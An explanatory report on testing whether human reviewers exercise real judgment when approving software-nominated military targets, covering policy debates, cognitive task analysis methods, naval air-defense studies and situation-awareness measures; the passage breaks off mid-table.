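# Testing human judgment over lethal autonomous decisions: cognitive task analysis and interface tests

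## What a human approval is supposed to do

Armed forces use software to search camera images, radar tracks and other sensor data for targets. In many of these systems, the software nominates a particular object or person for attack, and a human reviewer then approves or rejects the nomination. Interviews, observation and experiments can show, at least in part, whether the approval makes any difference to what happens next.

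In September 2026, Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the US Congress's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", Military Times reported. She argued that the person who formally makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the machine's recommendation, and that AI has cut some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA added that when the steps towards a strike follow each other that fast, it is hard to establish afterwards whether a person exercised any discernment.

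The commission had opened the hearing with a case from Iraq in which human judgment changed the outcome. In 2004 Nick Ellison, an Army squad leader on a census patrol in Kirkuk, came upon two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic, and ordered his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. They would have matched a target profile of "armed men, firing, near a patrol."

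### One attack, from sensor to impact

Suppose a surveillance drone is circling over a road behind a front line when a truck comes into view. People have already chosen where the drone should look and what profile of heat, shape and movement its software matches against, and a commander has decided how much civilian harm is acceptable for this kind of target. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out at the hearing that a machine following such rules is working within a framework that humans made. But these earlier choices govern whole classes of cases, and nobody has yet judged this particular truck.

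The software then finds a match and nominates the truck. It may show the reviewer a cropped picture with a score and a ranking. This step also leaves out the other vehicles on the road, the minutes of footage before the match, and the second-best explanation. The reviewer can see these only if the station lets them go back to the raw material.

A person can stop the attack most easily during the review. The reviewer can reject the nomination, compare it with another source, or ask for the drone to make a second pass. If someone else, such as a commander, has the authority to approve, that person can also refuse, but will depend heavily on what the reviewer reports.

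Whether anyone can still intervene after an approved weapon is released depends on the weapon. Some homing munitions lock on to a target only after launch, and their users rely on tactics and timing to ensure that the intended target is the only one in the seeker's field when it switches on. If a munition can't be recalled, human influence ends at release. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition (a drone that circles and then dives on its target), left the operator in control until the final dive, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a legal analysis of July 2026. In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 2025, operators picked the final targets on their screens, but the drones could continue without a radio link. An abort therefore requires a working link, a weapon that can still turn away, and,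 though this is easy to overlook, a person who keeps watching after approving the strike.

The decision window is the time between the nomination's appearance and the last moment at which a human decision can change the outcome. It closes at release for some weapons and a few seconds before impact for others. An approval can also become outdated within that window. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. The human approved an attack on a formation that no longer exists, so it is unclear whether the swarm may now hunt for single tanks presumed to have belonged to it.

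### In the loop, on the loop, and in control

Two phrases dominate the public discussion. A system with a human in the loop attacks only after a person authorizes it, while a system with a human on the loop attacks unless a person stops it. If the person does nothing, whether because of distraction, doubt or a dead radio, only the second system attacks. Both phrases are useful shorthand, but states have not universally agreed on them as legal classes, according to Outlook India's survey of the debate, *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*

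The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the directive that governs American weapons of this sort, classifies them by the operator's role. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An operator-supervised one can do the same but lets the operator step in and end an engagement, which roughly corresponds to a human on the loop. A semi-autonomous system engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, which roughly corresponds to a human in the loop. It can also find and identify potential targets, cue them to the operator, rank them and time the shot, provided that the operator decides which targets to engage, so the only difference from an autonomous weapon can be a single click by the operator.

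Policy can move a weapon from one category to another without any change to its hardware. Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final decision once the drone has found a potential target. In practice, the people who use the drone have chosen to keep a human in the loop. By contrast, a Russian drone that struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 reportedly chose its specific target, probably propane tanks, by itself after operators had steered it to the site.

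These labels describe where the person sits in the sequence but not what the person does there. Diplomats and campaigners coined a different phrase for that, "meaningful human control". Article 36, a London organisation that works on the law and policy of weapons, has called for such control "over individual attacks". In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for a UN meeting in April 2016, Heather Roff and Article 36's Richard Moyes derive the requirement from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a human who simply presses "fire" when a computer indicates a target, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any substantive sense.

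Roff and Moyes were candid that "meaningful" worked mainly as a marker for something that states had yet to define together, and that where to draw the line would be a political decision. They did give general conditions under which human control over a technology grows:

- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent.
- The user has accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the context in which it will operate.
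- People can act and intervene in time, where "in time" may mean anything from picoseconds to days.
- Someone is accountable for the result.

They also asked for interfaces that suit the practical user, not "an ideal user in a lab". This request is directly relevant to how tests should be run.

The American standard is worded differently. The 2023 directive requires a weapon's design to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. Just Security finds no formal or agreed definition of that phrase, and the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level changes with the environment in which the weapon operates. This reasoning has some merit, since a ship's crew under missile attack and an analyst studying a house over several days do not need the same procedure. But the vagueness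 also means that a programme office can assert that its system meets the standard and nobody can show that it does not.

The U.S. Department of Defense directive also sets more concrete requirements. The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, give transparent feedback on system status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The military departments must certify that operators are trained to exercise appropriate judgment, and must review that training periodically so that operators and commanders understand what the autonomy can and cannot do under realistic conditions. Before certain autonomous weapons go into service, three senior officials must verify that the interfaces, doctrine and training "have been demonstrated" to allow such judgment. This is close to a testing requirement, although the directive sets no measure of judgment or passing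 score.

The directive also has a gap where a machine nominates targets and a person approves them. A purely semi-autonomous system does not need the senior review, so it does not have to provide the demonstration that the review requires, though the rules on interfaces and training still apply. The directive also does not cover systems that are not weapon systems. On a plain reading, this could exclude software that only nominates targets and is separate from any weapon. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

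### Where policy stands

Directive 3000.09 is under revision. In June 2026 the White House published a presidential memorandum to speed up the military's adoption of AI (Weaver, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, 8 June 2026). The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive. That period ended in September, but news searches have found no published rewrite, and press coverage of the September hearing still treated the 2023 text as the rule. In February 2026, the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic had clashed over, among other things, the use of Anthropic's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. Congress is working on its own rules, and a Senate panel has approved a draft, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

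In April 2026, the Pentagon revised its doctrine on joint targeting, the official procedures by which US forces decide what to fire at, without disclosing the change publicly. Bloomberg reporters reviewed the document, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carried their account. In a new chapter on the future, the drafters describe current practice as human in the loop and foresee a shift towards "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", or on the loop in the terms used above. They add that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". This forecast does not itself authorize such systems. The drafters acknowledge serious moral and legal dilemmas and call for unambiguous ethical guidelines, which the doctrine does not contain. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in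 the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That may well be accurate, but it only places a person in the sequence and does not answer Mysyshyn's question.

International rules are at least two years away. States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under a UN treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. On 21 November 2026, its parties, meeting in Geneva, gave a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). About 100 countries had wanted binding rules on a short timetable, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. The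 convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a text, as Texas Public Radio stressed in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and reminded governments that 163 states had called for negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before.

States agreed in September on basic elements of a definition of lethal autonomous weapons. The Red Cross's definition covers weapons that, once activated, select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention. If a treaty uses a similar definition, it will not cover weapons that wait for a person's approval. Governments will then have a good reason to keep an approval button in the design, whether or not the person pressing it exercises any judgment.

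### A definition that a test can use

"Meaningful" and "appropriate" cannot serve as pass criteria as they stand, but Roff and Moyes's second premise can be made into one with some work. A person who presses the button without clarity or awareness would have pressed it even if the evidence had been bad. This suggests calling an approval *substantive* if the person who gave it understood the evidence, could have refused or waited, and would probably have refused had the evidence been bad.

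The last clause is the one that an experimenter can get hold of, and a little probability shows why it matters. Let $w$ be the share of nominations that are wrong. Let $a_W$ be the probability that the reviewer approves a wrong nomination, and $a_R$ the probability that the reviewer approves a right one. Among the approved nominations, the share of wrong ones is then

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{approved}) = \frac{w\,a_W}{w\,a_W + (1-w)\,a_R}.$$

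If the reviewer approves wrong and right nominations at the same rate, then $a_W = a_R$, the two terms cancel, and the result is $w$, the proportion of errors in the original nominations. This is true whether the reviewer approves everything or rejects half of the list at random. Random rejection reduces the number of attacks, but not the proportion that are wrong.

A single approval is not enough to determine $a_W$. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a decision he made while leading a Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in August 2009. Radio intercepts placed the enemy close by, his snipers reported movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorized them to fire, they engaged the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. By his account, he weighed several sources and was free to hold fire, so the approval may well have been substantive even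 though it was wrong. But he might also have fired even if one of the three sources had disagreed. Neither this one event nor his memory of it can show whether he would have. A test can, because a tester can present many cases, deliberately make some of them bad, and count the approvals.

Six things have to be in place before the answer can depend on the evidence in this way.

The reviewer needs an *understanding* of what the evidence shows, how old it is and where it came from. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, a Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in Minab and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. Satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show that the building was inside a Revolutionary Guard compound until a wall separated the two, sometime between 2013 and 2016. The Pentagon has not released its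 findings, and whether AI helped choose the target remains unclear, but the case shows how a reviewer working from an old map or image could mistake a school for part of a military base.

Understanding does not guarantee *discrimination*, the ability to approve the right nominations and reject the wrong ones. A reviewer may correctly explain every symbol on the screen in an interview and still approve wrong nominations. Experiments on automation bias (the tendency to follow an automated aid against other available evidence) give reason to expect this.

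A reviewer who spots the error needs the *freedom to refuse or delay*. A station may have no "wait" control, or a commander may treat each rejection as an offence to be explained but let approvals pass without comment. The Military Times report on the hearing lists authority alongside time and information for this reason.

The reviewer also needs *a fair display*. If the screen shows only the evidence that supports the nomination, even a careful and independent reviewer will approve it, and will be reasoning correctly from the evidence shown.

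The remaining two are *enough attention* and *enough time*, which people often confuse. A reviewer may have a minute for each case, which is enough time, but be too tired by the fourth hour to use it. Another may be alert but get only eight seconds, or may recognise the mistake promptly but press "abort" after the weapon can no longer turn away.

The main aim of human approval is discrimination, meaning that reviewers catch the wrong nominations, and any serious test has to count those catches. The other parts of approval matter because a good score in the test might not hold in the field. Testers can plant only the errors they thought of, and a reviewer who does not understand the evidence will have nothing to fall back on when a new kind appears. Refusing a nomination has no consequences in a laboratory but may end a career in a headquarters. Catches at ten nominations an hour are poor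 evidence of how reviewers will perform at forty. Designers also can't tell from the score alone whether to repair the training, the screen, the staffing or the chain of command.

The definition omits two of Roff and Moyes's conditions, the reliability of the machine and accountability after the event. Both matter to the wider question of control, but an approval given by reflex is not a judgment even when both are met.

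### A review station for the calculations

The arguments about workload, errors and time use an imaginary review station with round figures. One reviewer receives 40 nominations an hour over a five-hour shift, 200 in all. One in twenty is wrong, or ten a shift, which averages one every half hour. A nomination is wrong if the attack would hit something or someone that the commander did not intend to attack or may not lawfully attack. Each wrong nomination carries some sign of the error that a reviewer could find at the station. Each nomination has a decision window of 90 seconds. The reviewer is in the loop, so a nomination that is not approved within the window lapses and no attack follows.

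Ranking reviewers by overall accuracy can favor the worse one. If ten of 200 nominated attacks are wrong, a reviewer who approves everything makes the right decision 95% of the time but prevents none of the wrong attacks. A more cautious colleague rejects eight of the ten wrong nominations and also 19 of the 190 right ones. The colleague makes only 179 correct decisions, or 89.5%, but just two of the 173 attacks they approve are wrong, about 1.2% instead of 5%.

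Losing the 19 targets still matters. The 2023 directive expressly states that minimizing failure does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets. A reviewer who rejected all 200 nominations would exercise no more judgment than one who approved them all.

Two hundred windows of 90 seconds add up to exactly five hours, the length of the shift. A reviewer who used the whole window for every nomination would work without a pause, and could do so only if the nominations arrived at perfectly even intervals.

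## Finding out what the human has to judge: cognitive task analysis

Before testers can assess whether the reviewer at that station exercises judgment, they have to list the judgments a nomination calls for. The operating manual is little help, because a reviewer can follow its steps of opening the image, checking the map and pressing a button without noticing that the truck has stopped outside a clinic. If the list omits a judgment, no test item will cover it, and the test won't detect reviewers who fail to make it.

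Cognitive task analysis (CTA) is a family of interview and observation methods that uncover the cues, knowledge and decisions behind skilled work. *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods* (Militello, 2026) traces the phrase to the late 1970s, when machines were taking over repetitive physical work and older task analysis, which recorded what workers visibly did, no longer captured the difficult part of many jobs. CTA gives testers a set of decision requirements, which are the judgments the task demands, each listed with the cues it needs, what makes it hard and the usual errors.

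Experts seldom list all the steps and cues they use when simply asked. Johnson (2025), in *Cognitive Task Analysis in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, says that experts teaching without CTA omit up to 40–70% of key steps or cues, but gives no source for the figure. Most CTA methods therefore start from something the expert has done.

### The critical decision method

Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how experienced people decide under pressure, developed the best-known of these methods, the critical decision method, with two colleagues in 1988. They were working with fireground commanders for the U.S. Army Research Institute, according to *Critical Decision Method* on Klein's website. In 1989 Klein, Roberta Calderwood and Donald MacGregor described the procedure in a journal. By then interviewers had also used it with tank platoon leaders, paramedics and engineers. The interviewer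 takes the expert through one real event, usually in four passes, which Klein's website calls "multiple sweeps".

In the first sweep, they choose an incident that the expert handled personally and in which experience made a difference, such as a nomination that a reviewer almost approved. The expert then tells the story from beginning to end while the interviewer mostly listens.

In the second sweep, the interviewer and the expert build the timeline. The interviewer retells the story and the expert corrects it. Together they put times to the events and mark the points where the expert's understanding changed or another action was possible. This shows gaps in the account. If the expert says "then we realized it was a bus" and nothing on the timeline explains the realization, the timeline is missing a cue.

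In the third sweep, the interviewer returns to each marked point and asks what the person saw, what they took it to mean, what they expected to happen next, and whether they considered anything else. Nick Ellison, who held fire on the wedding party in Kirkuk, would describe the panic on the gunman's face in answer to these questions. That detail is useful to a designer because a camera on a high-flying drone may not resolve a face.

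In the last sweep, the interviewer asks hypothetical questions such as "What if the footage had been ten minutes older?", "What if the truck had turned towards the village?" and "Would a beginner have noticed?" The answers suggest which cues the decision depended on. They also come close to showing whether the person would have refused if the evidence had been bad, which is the question in the definition of a substantive approval. But they are only the expert's predictions about themselves, so a tester can turn them into test items but can't count them as results.

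### Shorter interviews and goal trees

A critical decision interview can take two hours, and conducting one well takes practice. The U.S. Navy wanted something its instructors could use, so Militello led a two-and-a-half-year project to simplify the method. She and Rob Hutton published the result, Applied Cognitive Task Analysis, in 1998. It consists of three interviews, which analysts can use together or separately.

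The task diagram takes about 20 minutes. The expert breaks the job into three to six steps and says which ones require hard thinking. The knowledge audit then collects short examples of expertise, such as an anomaly the expert spotted, a trick of the trade, or a time when the equipment was misleading. For each example, the interviewer asks about the cues and strategies involved and why the task is difficult. In the simulation interview, the expert works through a prepared incident, which can be as simple as a page of text. The expert then goes back over each major event and explains the situation, the cues, and the mistakes a less experienced person would make. Since every expert gets the same incident, the analyst can compare their answers directly.

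Militello tested the package on 23 graduate students who had never done CTA. After a six-hour workshop, 12 of them interviewed firefighters and 11 interviewed naval electronic warfare technicians. Raters found the material relevant, accurate and mostly about thinking rather than procedure. This is encouraging for a test team without psychologists, but the ratings covered only what the students collected, so they would not have revealed a judgment the students missed.

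In goal-directed task analysis, which the engineer Mica Endsley developed, the analyst asks experts for the main goal of the job, splits it into subgoals, and lists the decisions under each one. For every decision, the experts name what they would ideally want to know, whether or not their present equipment provides it. The analyst sorts these needs into what is present, what it means and what will probably happen next, which are the three levels of situation awareness. The resulting tree covers the whole job well but contains much less about how decisions go wrong. Incident interviews are good at revealing this, so an analysis of target approval would benefit from using both methods.

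### USS Vincennes and the officers of the AEGIS cruisers

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the airliner for a fighter descending towards the ship. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) reports that the team in the combat information center had three minutes and 40 seconds to decide. Five people at separate displays reported that the aircraft was descending, but the ship's data tapes later showed that it had been climbing.

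One explanation for this is that the displays kept no history of the altitude. To see a trend on such a system, an operator has to remember that a contact was at 14,000 feet a minute ago, read 10,000 now, and subtract, all while watching several other contacts. The Navy's official investigation instead emphasized "stress, task fixation, and an unconscious distortion of data". A better display should prevent the error if the first explanation is right, but if the second is right, a crew that expects an attack may misread that display too.

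The Navy set up a research program, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), in response to this case and an opposite one, in which the captain of USS Stark held fire on an aircraft that then attacked his ship. To find out what air-defense officers judge, researchers interviewed them about real incidents on cruisers with AEGIS, the radar and weapons system that Vincennes carried. The study appeared in a conference paper, Kaempf, Miller and Wolf's *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center* (1993), and then in a journal article, Kaempf, Klein and colleagues' *Decision Making in Complex Naval Command-and-Control Environments* (1996).

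Hutchins and colleagues report that the analysts identified 183 decisions in 14 incidents. Of these, 103 were assessments of the situation. The officers made about 87% of these assessments by feature matching, which means recognizing the situation as similar to one they knew. For the other 13%, they had to construct a story that made sense of incomplete or contradictory facts. The remaining 80 decisions were choices of action. The officers recognized what to do in 95% of these and compared options in only 5%, or about four cases.

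These counts suggest that deliberation is a poor measure of judgment. A test that required reviewers to list and weigh alternatives would fail most of these officers in most of their decisions. A fast approval may well be substantive if different cues would have led the reviewer to recognize a different situation. However, the counts probably understate how often officers compared options, because they may not remember a comparison that took half a second. The theory that experts choose by recognition was also Klein's own, and analysts who expected recognition may have been quick to code it.

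Only 20 of the 80 actions were meant to end the incident. The officers took 24 to put the ship in a better position, 22 to manage resources and 14 to get more information. A reviewer whose station offers only "approve" and "reject" can't take any of the other 60.

### The TADMUS display and its test

The program then measured how officers performed with existing displays. Six pairs, each a commanding officer and the tactical action officer who helps direct combat, went through four simulated scenarios of about 25 minutes. Hutchins and colleagues counted an average of 14 errors, with a range from 9 to 22, that could lead to deaths or serious political embarrassment. The officers carried out about half the actions their rules of engagement required.

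Two of the errors were engagements of Mirage fighters. The scorers counted them as errors because the officers had skipped a step, not necessarily because the aircraft were the wrong targets. In one case the skipped step was identifying the aircraft, and in the other it was warning and illuminating it. A test of approvals also needs to count skipped steps as errors, because a person can approve an attack on a legitimate target without exercising judgment.

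Many of the officers' mistakes were memory errors. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) report in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* that the officers confused track 7003 with track 7033, attached past events to the wrong aircraft, and held on to a first assessment after new information contradicted it. Some remembered a climbing aircraft as descending. They made this mistake in a laboratory, where no lives were at stake, which gives some support to the view that the display contributed to the Vincennes error.

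The researchers designed a new display around these findings. One panel plots an aircraft's altitude and range over time and replays the history whenever the officer selects it, so officers don't have to work out changes by subtraction. Another shows which responses the rules call for, and when. A third, "basis for assessment", lists the evidence for and against the current assessment and the assumptions behind it. The researchers deliberately left the decisions to the officers.

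Eight expert teams tested an earlier version of this display. Each team ran two scenarios with it and two without, in a balanced order, for a total of 32 runs. At set moments, the experimenters asked the teams which contacts mattered most and compared their answers with those of five independent experts. With the display, teams identified significantly more of the critical contacts early and midway through the scenarios, but not late, when the threats may have become obvious. They also took significantly more of the required defensive actions in time, and they talked less to exchange basic data. The number of aircraft they warned or illuminated with radar did not change.

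The display helped crews notice threats and defend the ship. Morrison and colleagues do not report whether it also made them more likely to hold fire on a civilian aircraft, even though the program began after that judgment failed in 1988 and a crew destroyed an airliner. The officers rated the "basis for assessment" panel highly for avoiding attacks on friendly and neutral aircraft, but they looked at the quick-reading panels more often. Because the teams used all the panels together, the study can't show which ones produced the gains.

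The training side of the effort addressed problems that a display can't fix. Arcadia Cognerati's *Why High Functioning Teams Fail with Dr Joan Johnston*, a podcast page, describes exercises built around planned events and followed by structured reviews. The planned events closely resemble test items, since an instructor has to decide in advance what a trainee should notice.

### Targeting cells and intelligence desks

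Naval air defense resembles target approval in its pace, but the objects on a cruiser's screen are aircraft and ships. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the U.S. government, analyzed a closer case for the Air Force, that of time-critical targets, such as mobile missile launchers, which can be attacked only briefly. *Applying Cognitive Work Analysis to Time Critical Targeting Functionality* (Means, Darling and Perron, 2004) breaks the work into 12 goals, then identifies the decisions each goal requires and the information the user needs for each decision. It groups these needs into areas of the display and compares the contractor's interface with the analysis, goal by goal.

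The 12 goals include "develop target ID", "determine target status" and "determine potential for collateral damage" as separate goals. A reviewer can get one right and another wrong, yet a single approval covers all three. A test that records only the final click doesn't show which ones the reviewer considered.

Means and colleagues also had experts rate each piece of information by how important it is and how easy it should be to reach on the screen. The first survey was so long that they regrouped the questions by the stages of an attack for the second, which went to Air Force users and experts. The ratings help designers lay out a crowded screen, but they are weaker evidence for testers, because an expert can rate an item as essential and still fail to look at it under pressure.

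Much of the evidence behind a nomination comes from intelligence analysts. In *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis*, Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues used the critical decision method with six experienced defense intelligence analysts. A frequent cue was a change from what the analysts considered normal for their subject, and they had learned what was normal by reading many reports. They also relied on colleagues to challenge their conclusions and on experience to know when they had done enough.

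The researchers conclude from this that software that extracts names and places from reports would save analysts a lot of reading but also stop them from learning what normal looks like. The same could happen at a review station. Someone who has watched a road for weeks may know that the baker's van always parks by the barracks at six, but someone who sees only the machine's nominations can't learn this. A test may therefore overestimate how well later reviewers will do if all its participants gained their expertise before the software arrived.

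### From a legal question to a test item

In the example of the surveillance drone and the truck, suppose the reviewer has to answer the question "Is this vehicle still a lawful target?" Under the laws of war, an object is a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage at the time. Even then, an attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive.

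That last judgment is the hardest to put into a table. In *Proportionality under Pressure*, a policy note on AI in targeting, Dorsey (2025) warns that decision-support software may reduce it to arithmetic. Armed forces already use casualty models and set cutoffs for the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs approval from higher up. The legal rule contains no such number. It requires a commander to weigh the expected harm against the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated, and the two have no common unit.

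The entries below are illustrative. In a real program they would come from interviews with people who do the work.

| Judgment | Cues | Sources | What makes it hard | Common error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this the truck that the earlier evidence describes? | Shape, load, damage, an unbroken path from the first sighting | Video back to the first sighting; a second sensor | Trees and bridges interrupt the view; trucks look alike | Attaching one truck's history to another |
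| Does its use make it a military objective? | Cargo, who loads it, where it stops | Uncropped video; dated intelligence reports | Soldiers and farmers drive the same models | Taking a high match score for an identification |
| Is that still true? | Unloading, a change of passengers, wounded people, a medical emblem | Live video; the age of every report | The nomination arrives with a conclusion attached | Keeping the first assessment after the facts change |
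| What civilian harm should the commander expect, and would it be excessive? | People nearby, use of the buildings, time of day, weapon effects, expected advantage | Wide view; current map; weapon data; the commander's stated aim | People indoors are invisible; harm and advantage have no common unit | Treating an estimate below the cutoff as the answer |

Each row then leads to something that the screen must offer and something that the tester can try.

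| Judgment | Display requirement | Test item |
|---|---|---|
| Same truck? | Show the whole track and mark each gap with its length | Two similar trucks pass under a bridge, and the software follows the wrong one |
| Military objective? | Keep the score apart from the observations; give access to the uncropped video | The score is high, but the wider picture shows villagers loading furniture |
| Still true? | Show the age of each item and mark changes since the nomination | Forty seconds into the window, the soldiers get out and a family gets in |
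| Excessive harm? | Show the harm estimate with its range, date and assumptions, next to the expected advantage | The casualty estimate stays the same while the cargo changes from missiles to blankets |

Each test item needs a matching version in which the troubling cue is absent and approval is correct. Otherwise, a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score. The versions with the cue will serve as seeded errors, which are wrong nominations that a tester places among the real ones.

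The last row has no simple answer key, since reasonable commanders may disagree about what is excessive. Testers can give the cases to a panel of commanders and lawyers beforehand, much as the TADMUS researchers used independent experts, and score only the cases on which the panel agrees. In the other cases, testers can still check whether the reviewer noticed the change and reported it to whoever decides.

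The table also gives a first idea of whether the station is workable. The reviewer has 90 seconds to make four judgments, while the Vincennes crew had 220 seconds and a roomful of people. That leaves the reviewer about 22 seconds for each judgment, if they start at once and do nothing else.

### Too few experts

CTA studies are small. The AEGIS counts come from 14 incidents and the intelligence study from six people. Suppose that a proportion $p$ of all experts would mention a certain cue in an interview. If an analyst interviews $n$ of them, chosen independently, the chance that at least one mentions it is

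$$P(\text{found}) = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

If one expert in five would mention a cue, an analyst who interviews six experts has a 74% chance of hearing about it, and needs 14 interviews to reach 95%. If only one in ten would mention it, the analyst needs 29 interviews to reach 95%. These numbers are optimistic, because experts who trained together tend to overlook the same things, and no number of interviews will reveal a cue that all of them miss.

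A larger group can check and extend a list drawn from a few interviews, as MITRE did with its surveys. Militello cites a study of nurses in which an independent sample judged the findings from critical decision interviews to be accurate and specific. Those findings included expertise missing from the training materials.

Software might make it practical to conduct more interviews. Johnson describes a 2025 experiment by Van den Bent and colleagues on transportation tasks, in which interviews by an AI took 10 minutes and interviews by a person took 35. The knowledge models built from the AI's interviews lacked about 20–30% of the concepts in the human-led ones, and the expert had never mentioned 19–32% of the AI-generated content. In a decision-requirements table, an invented cue would become a display requirement and then a test item, and reviewers would lose points for ignoring something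 that no expert uses.

Johnson also pools 15 studies and finds a moderate average benefit from AI support (0.55 standard deviations) but a loss of 0.3 when automation is high. These averages deserve less weight than the direct comparison because they combine very different outcomes, from training success to the completeness of an interview, and Johnson describes only two studies of full automation. The same review describes a more promising arrangement, tested in aviation, in which an AI listened to a human-led interview and alerted the interviewer to topics nobody had raised. Experts found those interviews as thorough as the fully manual ones and less repetitive.

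The analyst should be able to trace every entry in the table to a moment in a recording, whether a person or software drafted it. Hepenstal and colleagues linked each summarized statement by hand to the analyst who made it and the time of the remark, then sent the diagrams back to the analysts for correction.

### Memory and hindsight

People retell their incidents quite consistently. Militello cites research in which interviewees reported the same events in the same way three and five months after a first interview. But a consistent account can still be wrong. If an interviewer had reached the five people on the Vincennes before the tapes were reviewed, all five might have described a descending aircraft, although the tapes showed it climbing.

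Knowing how an event ended distorts memory too. Warning signs seem obvious after a wrongful strike, and people may forget the doubts they had before a successful one. Researchers usually guard against this by building the timeline from recordings and logs where they exist, and by using simulation interviews, in which the expert has to commit to an assessment before learning the outcome.

Analysts using the critical decision method look for unusual incidents because people remember them. This means they can miss routine approvals, which are the most likely to be reflexes. A reviewer who approves a strike on the 130th truck of a shift will not remember that truck a week later. To understand routine approvals, an analyst has to watch people work, or replay a few ordinary cases on the same day and ask what the reviewer was looking at.

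### Experts on systems that do not exist

No one has experience with a new review station, so analysts can only interview people who do related work, such as searching drone footage. But those people interpret the raw video themselves, while the future reviewer will start from the machine's conclusion. The incidents these interviewees describe may not include trusting a match score too much, because they never had a match score to trust.

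A new system changes the work that the analyst has just studied. David Woods and Sidney Dekker, two researchers on how people work with automation, called this the envisioned-world problem. In their account, people hold several incompatible ideas of what the future work will be like. These ideas are vague and few rest on evidence, but their supporters are confident in them. A developer may picture a reviewer calmly examining each nomination, while the commander who ordered the system may be counting on three times as many strikes.

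Woods and Dekker's preferred remedy is to make future work concrete enough for practitioners to run into problems with it. The analyst gives drone operators a mock-up of a planned station and a specific incident, rather than asking their opinion of the station. In the incident, for example, a nomination might change halfway through the window just as two more arrive. The simulation interview suits this well because the incident need not have happened. Analysts at MITRE have also adapted the knowledge audit to ask about working with automated partners. Militello describes integrated cognitive analysis, which combines interviews about past work with other human-factors methods. Teams have used it in military and space operations.

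A mock-up still won't produce the habits that reviewers form after six months of mostly correct nominations, so the first table for a new system is a set of guesses. The analyst should repeat the interviews once reviewers have used the system long enough to make mistakes nobody thought to list.

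## Whether the reviewer understands the evidence

A tester needs separate measures for whether reviewers have seen the evidence, whether they know what it implies, and how confident they feel about it. Suppose the software proposes a warehouse as a target, and a date in the corner of the screen shows that the latest image is three years old. One reviewer may look at the date without registering how old the image is. Another may know its age but not consider who may have moved into the building since. A third may feel certain without having looked at the date.

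### Eye movements and clicks

An eye tracker records where the reviewer looked and for how long, and the station's log records which images and maps they opened. Neither interrupts the work. If the reviewer had to press a button to see the uncropped video and never pressed it, the tester knows that the reviewer did not see it.

The records are much less informative when the reviewer did look. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules and inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty did not report it, although the eye tracker showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it. Gaze records can also mislead in the other direction, since a reviewer who never looked at an image's date may know it from the morning briefing. Reviewers who learn that someone counts their clicks may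 open every image just to have the clicks recorded.

### Questions during the task

A tester can find out what the reviewer knows by stopping the task and asking. Mica Endsley introduced a method for this, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), in 1988, and her goal trees supply the questions. The tester freezes a simulation at a moment the reviewer cannot predict, blanks the screens, asks a few questions and then resumes the simulation. The tester later compares the answers with the true state of the simulated world.

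In the 1990s Frank Durso and colleagues developed an alternative with air traffic controllers, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM). The task keeps running and the screen stays visible. The reviewer gets a signal that a question is waiting and accepts it when ready, and the experimenter times the answer. Someone who already knows the answer, or knows where to find it, will reply faster than someone who has to search. The delay before the reviewer accepts the question roughly indicates how busy they are.

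For the warehouse, the questions at Endsley's three levels of situation awareness might be these:

| Level | Freeze question, screen blank | Live question, screen visible |
|---|---|---|
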